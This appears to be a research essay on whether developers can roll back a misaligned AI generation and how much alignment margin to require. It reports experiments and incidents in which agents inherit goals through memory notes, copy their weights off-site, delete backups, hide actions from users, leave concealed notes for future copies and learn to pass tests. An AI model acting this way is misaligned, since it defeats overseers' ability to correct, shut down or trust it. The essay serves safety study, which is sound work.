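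Whether eight weeks is too long depends on how fast generations follow one another. MacRumors (2026) reports that OpenAI was bringing a version of another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to ChatGPT on 23 November, eight weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A fault that went unnoticed for that long could already be in the next model. The fastest failures that EleutherAI modelled happen about five months after AI labour reaches parity with human labour. Eight weeks is more than a third of that time, and the twelve weeks that passed before OpenAI told Australia is more than half.

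OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that should flag unusual behaviour by agents within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That would be thousands of times faster than in the Medicare case. But it would help only with behaviour that looks unusual when it happens, and an agent that writes slightly bad training examples might look like any other agent doing its job.

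### Whether the earlier model is good enough

Developers can easily store an old model, and they often keep one running. When the new filter on Fable 5 blocks a request, for example, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. It is harder to know whether the old model has the same fault. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. The company could see that the earlier version was more balanced, but without a regular test it had no good measure of how much sycophancy remained.

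Rolling back a succession has the further problem that the earlier model built the misaligned one. Suppose a line starts just above the toy rule's threshold, and developers notice nothing until the third successor. If they return to the first system and let it start again, they will get the same line of successors. Rollback gives them another attempt, but they have to work out what to change in the first system and repair it before they continue.

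OpenAI withdrew the finished GPT-6.1 Astra but will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It plans to look for the root cause and then train with rewards for the correct behaviour. The plan is reasonable if the fault arose late in training. But if OpenAI relies on the rewards without finding the cause, the next model may learn only to pass the tests that its predecessor failed.

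The fault may also be tied to an ability OpenAI wants. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at respecting limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Developers who return to an earlier model lose the newer model's abilities along with its faults, and will be under pressure to restore those abilities.

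The case also supports the incremental argument in one respect. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the model before it, but the next version was worse. People compared the two, saw that the trend had reversed, and stopped the release.

### What a withdrawn model leaves behind

A misaligned model could still influence later generations after it was withdrawn, because they might be trained on text it had written. OpenAI, for instance, trains its chat models partly on example answers written by earlier models.

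Developers could try to remove the harmful examples, but a trait can pass through data that contains no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. The researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the output, which contained only numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes enthusiastically chose the cat.

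Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in a small Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Gemma model. The effect may depend on the training method. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers might be able to avoid the effect by training differently. But OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outside researchers cannot easily check the explanation for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

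A goal can also outlive a model without any training. Many AI agents have a memory, made up of notes that they write in one session and read in later ones. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* tested whether a misaligned agent would use this memory to pass on a goal. The researchers gave an agent instructions that made it misaligned, but put it in a situation where it could not act on its goal. They then started a second agent with the same memory, ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, in a situation where it could act on that goal. In one scenario, the second agent deleted the only copy of a team's operating guides because it followed an instruction in the notes.

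The experiment covered 20 scenarios and 11 models, with eight runs of each combination. It closely resembles a rollback, because in most runs the second agent was the same model as the first, with the notes but without the instructions that had misaligned the first agent.

| Condition | Runs in which the second agent carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| Instructions stated the goal | 58% |
| Instructions stated only values, such as the importance of staying in operation | 18% |
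| No misaligned instructions | 0% |

These rates leave out Claude Fable 5, because safety filters blocked most of its scenarios. The goals could last a long time. In ten tests, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. In eight of those tests, the sessions added many new notes to the memory, and in five of those eight, the goal remained about as effective as at the start. In another, the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and recorded a warning, and later agents stopped obeying the note. An aligned successor can therefore do some of the cleaning itself, but in these tests it often didn't.

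The researchers tested two defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario. Without any defence, the second agent carried out the goal in 71% of runs. When another AI screened each note before it entered the memory, the rate fell to 34%. The screening worked better on openly harmful goals, because notes about subtler ones read like ordinary advice. When the researchers removed the memory, the first agent wrote the goal into an ordinary file in 74% of sessions. The second agent, which had to come across that file during other work, carried out the goal in 11% of runs.

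The researchers searched for instructions that would produce the behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it would occur naturally. Misalignment that comes from training might also behave differently from misalignment that comes from instructions. But the paper cites real cases of similar behaviour. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for future copies of itself, and OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own long sessions, including instructions to conceal mistakes.

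The surest remedy is to delete everything the bad generation produced, but when AI does most of the work, that could mean losing a lot of it. If AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI estimates, the last t months account for 1 − 2^(−t/5) of all the AI work ever done. A fault that went unnoticed for eight weeks could then have affected more than a fifth of that work, and after five months it could have affected half. Developers would be tempted to remove only what looked suspicious and keep the rest, but subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that this would be enough.

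### Who could stop a generation, and whether they would

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update on its own, and it had a popular earlier version to offer instead. The Fable 5 case shows that a government can also cut off users' access to a model within a day. However, an order about who may use a model might not stop its developer from using it to build the next one, and that use matters most in a succession.

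The government and the company also disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said much weaker models could find the same software flaws. It argued that companies could hardly release advanced models if every isolated bypass led to a withdrawal, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The model itself came back unchanged, but with an added filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when such a bypass calls for action. Without an agreed standard for alignment faults, people could lose time arguing about whether to roll back a generation.

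Companies have sometimes stopped despite competition. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day its main rival launched a new model. But this was easier than withdrawing a released model would have been, because no customers depended on it yet. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to one that continues.

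Outsiders with the authority to act also have to hear about the fault. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

### Whether the system would resist

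Neither OpenAI's account of GPT-4o nor Anthropic's account of Fable 5 describes any resistance from the model. This is weak evidence about later generations. GPT-4o mostly answered questions, and OpenAI controlled the computers it ran on. An AI that writes code, manages the computers it runs on and trains its successor would have far more ways to interfere with a rollback.

Two scenarios in the memory experiment involved actions that would defeat a rollback. In one, an agent tried to copy its weights to an outside machine so that a copy would keep running after a shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in one of eight runs when a misaligned copy of itself had written the note, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. In the other scenario, an agent deleted the only off-site backup. When one model succeeds another, that backup might be the earlier model. The tools had no real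 effect and the researchers had planted the goals, so the results show only that an otherwise aligned model may attempt such actions when it inherits an instruction.

The agents attempted the inherited action in 72% of runs where they had the opportunity, but also in 32% of runs where they didn't. These mistimed attempts would give developers a chance to catch the agents. But in 53% of the runs where the second agent carried out a goal stated in the first agent's instructions, it did not tell the user about the action.

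Resistance could also be hard to recognise, because an AI would not need to escape or delete anything. If developers rely on an AI to investigate a fault in its own generation, the AI could describe the fault as minor or recommend a repair that leaves the cause in place.

### When each condition would fail

Rollback has worked for deployed products, but none of the models in these cases had built its successors without human checking. All five conditions are easiest to meet before a model does that.

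Rollback depends on people noticing faults in time. That condition is the first to fail, and it arguably already failed in the Medicare case. So far, people have had time to recover from late discoveries. They will have less time once AI systems can produce a new generation faster than people can find faults in the last one.

The next condition to fail would be access to clean data and code. It weakens as soon as AI systems write much of the material that goes into their successors, which they have begun to do. It fails when people can no longer separate a misaligned generation's work from everything built on it, which could happen well before full automation.

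Trusted earlier models remain available for longer, because a stored model doesn't get worse. But developers would have none left if a fault turned out to be older than the last generation that people examined thoroughly. Even a trusted model might be too weak to do the work of later systems or maintain the code they had written.

People would gradually become less willing to roll back the latest generation of AI as companies and public services came to depend on it. A hospital could manage for a day without a chatbot update, but not necessarily without the system that ran its records. The people in charge could also keep the formal authority to order a withdrawal after losing the ability to carry it out.

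Resistance to rollback is probably the last failure to appear, because a system needs both a reason to resist and the ability to succeed. It is also the hardest to recover from, since a system that can block one rollback can probably block the next.

Rollback is by definition impossible after handoff. From then on, the premise that people get only one try is true, though only for failures that the AI systems would not correct themselves. Before handoff, the premise can be false, but only while all five conditions hold, and people might not realise that one has failed until they attempt a rollback.

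Developers could find out sooner by practising a rollback. They could extend the planted-fault experiment by withdrawing both the faulty system and its successor, then training a replacement from an earlier model. If the fault reappeared, something the withdrawn systems left behind would have carried it. Developers could also measure how long staff take to notice a fault by not telling them about the exercise. The exercise would reveal much less about whether developers would be willing to withdraw a commercial model or whether the system would resist, because nobody loses money by withdrawing a model that was never for sale, and a capable system might recognise the exercise and cooperate.

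## How much safety margin to leave when the threshold is unknown

If developers might not be able to undo a handoff, they have to decide beforehand how far inside the basin the system should be. This *safety margin* is the gap they leave between the system's measured alignment and the estimated threshold.

### What a safety factor rests on

Engineers often express a margin as a safety factor, which is the load that would break a part divided by the greatest load they expect it to carry. A cable that breaks at 50 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 10 has a safety factor of 5. The surplus covers weak batches of steel, wear, and loads nobody planned for. Aircraft designers commonly use a factor of only 1.5, because extra strength adds weight. They can accept this smaller margin because they test structures thoroughly and airlines keep inspecting them.

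Engineers can set these factors because they measure strength and load in the same units and have records of many cable failures. If cables with a factor of 3 keep failing in some use, engineers can require a factor of 5.

AI developers have no record of failed successions, and the safety factor they calculate depends on the scale they choose. Suppose a system's alignment is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.80. Dividing the first by the second gives a factor of 1.125, which looks thin. The toy rule measures error instead, so the same system has an error of 0.10, the threshold is 0.20, and the factor is 2. The cable's factor is the same in tonnes or pounds because weight has a natural zero, but nobody has shown that alignment has one.

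Anthropic's first policy on catastrophic risk, from 2023, included something like a safety factor for capability: a sixfold buffer below the level at which a model would become dangerous. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer to require. Developers can test capability much more directly than alignment.

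### The margin in numbers

Without a record of failures, developers could calculate a margin from their uncertainty. Suppose they estimate from tests that a system's alignment is 0.90, with a standard error of 0.03, and believe the threshold is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected margin is 0.10. If the two uncertainties are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.05²), or about 0.058, so the margin is about 1.7 standard deviations. If both are also normally distributed, the system has about a 4% chance of being below the threshold.

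| Standard deviation of the threshold | Chance of being below it, with this test | With a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.10 | 16.9% | 15.9% |

In the second row, measuring the system perfectly would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the threshold. Halving that uncertainty would reduce the chance from 17% to 4%. Developers in this position would gain more from experiments on basin width than from a better alignment test.

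To get the chance of being below the threshold down to 1%, developers would need a reading of about 0.94 in the first row. No reading would be enough in the second row, where even a system known to be perfectly aligned would have a 2.3% chance of being below the threshold, because the normal curve allows thresholds above 1. A threshold above 1 would mean that no starting alignment is enough, which is roughly what happens in EleutherAI's model when leakage is high.

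The two errors may not be independent, and a correlation between them could lower or raise the risk. If developers used the same test to measure the system's alignment and to estimate the threshold, and the test always reads too high, the errors partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 4% chance to about 1%. But a system that is more capable than developers realise might both look better aligned than it is and need to be better aligned than they estimated. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the chance to about 8%.

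The normal curve also gives very low probability to thresholds far from the estimate. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the process so badly that the threshold could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With a reading of 0.95, the original calculation puts the chance of failure at 0.5%, but allowing for this possibility raises it to about 1.5%.

Bias in the test is a bigger problem. If the system has learned to pass the test and its score is 0.05 too high, the real chance in the first row is about 20%. The calculation also treats alignment as a single number, so a system with several components would need a margin for each.

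### Three ways to decide

Knowing that the chance of failure is 4% is not enough to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose starting an unsupervised succession is worth 1 unit to the developers and a failed one does 10 units of harm.

Under the *expected value* rule, developers multiply each outcome's value by its probability and start if the total is positive. At a 4.3% chance of failure the total is 1 − 0.43, or 0.57, so they start. At 17% it is −0.69, so they don't. The rule's weakness is that it needs a number for how bad failure would be. These totals use a loss of 10 units, which is hard to defend if failure could kill everyone. With a loss of 100, developers should start only if the chance of failure is below 1%, so they should refuse at 4.3% too.

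Under the *worst case* rule, developers compare only the worst outcome of each choice. They would refuse whether the risk was 17%, 4% or one in a million, giving up the whole benefit for as long as any doubt remained. The rule is less clear if a rival might go ahead with a less aligned system, because refusing then has a bad worst case too. A milder version plans for the worst *plausible* values. Using 5% limits, the system's alignment could be as low as 0.85 and the threshold as high as 0.88, so developers would again refuse. They would need a reading of at least about 0.93 to go ahead if the threshold's standard deviation were 0.05, and no reading would be high enough if it were 0.10.

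The third rule is to wait when a step cannot be undone and more information is coming. If the chance of failure is 4% and a year of experiments would show for certain which side of the threshold the system is on, waiting is better than starting now as long as the delay loses less than about 40% of the benefit. If the experiments would detect only half of the bad cases, that limit falls to 20%. If the chance of failure is 17%, the experiments would have to detect at least 45% of bad cases before a clean result could justify starting. The best audit tool found 58% of planted faults, but tools did much worse on the hardest models.

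Waiting can turn into never going ahead, since there is always more to learn. Developers can guard against this by deciding beforehand which results would satisfy them. The rule also matters much less while rollback works, because the loss from a failed generation is then far less than 10 units.

### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for applying them to reinforcement learning. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

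The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend that developers track how often a model recognises tests and set levels that would block further progress. These levels limit how untrustworthy the measurements may become, but they don't specify how well aligned the model has to be. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside the company after training, when it would build its successor. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted whether the plan would be enough but thought it far better than current practice.

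OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends heavily on isolating models from the internet. For Astra, it also required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. OpenAI's older framework defines its levels by capability, and above those levels safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

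Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, but did not lower any existing safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

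The July 2026 version recommends that any company whose AI dramatically accelerates research make a "strong argument" that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument should meet very high standards of evidence, since AI systems may have produced much of that evidence and could have manipulated it. But Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic says it may also pause in other cases.

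Neither company appears to have stated a margin on alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest, where Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in its models. Two reviewers could both accept that phrase while one took it to mean 4% and the other 0.4%. The report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, which is the kind of uncertainty about the threshold that most affects the calculation above.

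On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Announcing early leaves some safety margin on capability, but not on alignment.

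On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. After training a model, it will wait at least two weeks before letting that model help train the next, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that safety work is exempt and that Amodei wants US law to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

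These waits are safety margins measured in time. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the Medicare incident, so a two-week wait would have ended long before the discovery, while a 60-day wait would have been just long enough.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, and that the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki accepts that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Capping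 capability could still help with the safety margin, because the threshold is less likely to move if capability stays within a range that developers have studied.

### When a rival may start first

Both companies make some of their precautions depend on competitors. Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* examines that reasoning with a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and expected damage of r to both players. If both start, the damage might add up to 2r. Or it might stay at r, if such processes either always end in disaster or never do. One player's payoffs are:

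| | Rival starts, damage adds up | Rival starts, damage doesn't add up | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | −r | 0 |

When the damage from both players adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does. If r is 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. If r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both still start and each ends up with −1/2, though each would have had 0 if both had held back. If r is 3/2, starting harms even the player who does it, so neither should start. Conitzer thinks most people at the FAR.AI event would have put r much higher than that.

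If the damage is the same whether one or both players start, and r is 3/2, each player does best by doing what the rival does. Holding back when the rival holds back gives 0 instead of −1/2, and starting when the rival starts gives −1/2 instead of −3/2. This is a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other doesn't make the house any safer by sitting in the dark. He thinks both would end up lighting candles mainly out of habit, because their earlier, smaller candles never burned the house down, and that they should be able to agree not to light any.

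In the game, rivalry shrinks the margin. In the worked example, the harm from a disaster is 10 times the benefit, so r is 10 times the chance of failure. Suppose two developers have systems equally likely to fail, and the threshold's standard deviation is 0.05. The third row below is a case between Conitzer's extremes, where a second start adds half as much damage as the first.

| How a developer decides | Highest acceptable chance of failure | Margin required |
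|---|---|---|
| Jointly with the rival, damage adds up | 5% | 0.096 |
| Alone, damage adds up | 10% | 0.075 |
| Alone after the rival starts, half the damage adds up | 20% | 0.049 |
| Alone after the rival starts, damage doesn't add up | Any | None |

In the last row, a developer would start even with a system that was certain to fail. A clause in OpenAI's framework could work in a similar way. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If a rival's system already poses the full risk, a second reckless system adds none and so meets that condition.

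The less developers know about the threshold, the more easily each can argue that holding back would save nobody. If both developers face the same unknown threshold, a high one would probably make both systems fail, so their failures would tend to coincide. The correlation between the two systems' margins is about 0.74 when the threshold's standard deviation is 0.05, and 0.92 when it is 0.10.

### The dispute over pace

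Amodei wants governments to change the incentives. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that AI companies host independent evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of progress, and that they coordinate with China on safety. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

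The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, accuses Anthropic of driving the race it warns about. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (18 November 2026) promotes a statement whose signatories include Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and push for a binding law that would make its competitors stop too.

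The institute's evidence includes Claude's share of Anthropic's code, METR's estimate of faster progress and the abandoned promise to pause. This shows that Anthropic is accelerating, which the company reports too, but not that its systems are outside the basin. The institute would need to prove they are outside it only if developers may proceed until somebody proves them wrong. When the threshold is unknown, there is a good case for putting the burden of proof on those who want to start.

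Both sides want laws that bind every company. They disagree about what Anthropic should do until such laws exist, which depends mainly on whether its participation makes the world safer. The institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That estimate covers AI in general, but if it applied to a single handoff, r would be above 1 in the worked example and a developer with no rival should hold back. Someone who accepts the estimate can still defend continuing by arguing either that most of the danger would exist anyway or that taking part reduces it. Amodei argues that taking part reduces it, because he thinks competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices. Conitzer's game leaves out that possibility, because in the game starting never reduces the damage.

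In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice if it couldn't. The promise to stop depends on the company's ability to recognise when it should. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, which would remove the worry about authoritarian states. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that the plan gives officials a kill switch without any way to hold them accountable, and lets the largest companies write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker.

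Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect on the margin depends on how Anthropic uses the time. In the worked example with the wider uncertainty, raising the system's measured alignment from 0.90 to 0.95 would cut the chance of failure from 17% to about 8%. Halving the uncertainty about the threshold instead would cut it to 4%. Anthropic has described work on security and on better training data, which could help raise alignment. Finding the threshold would take experiments on succession.
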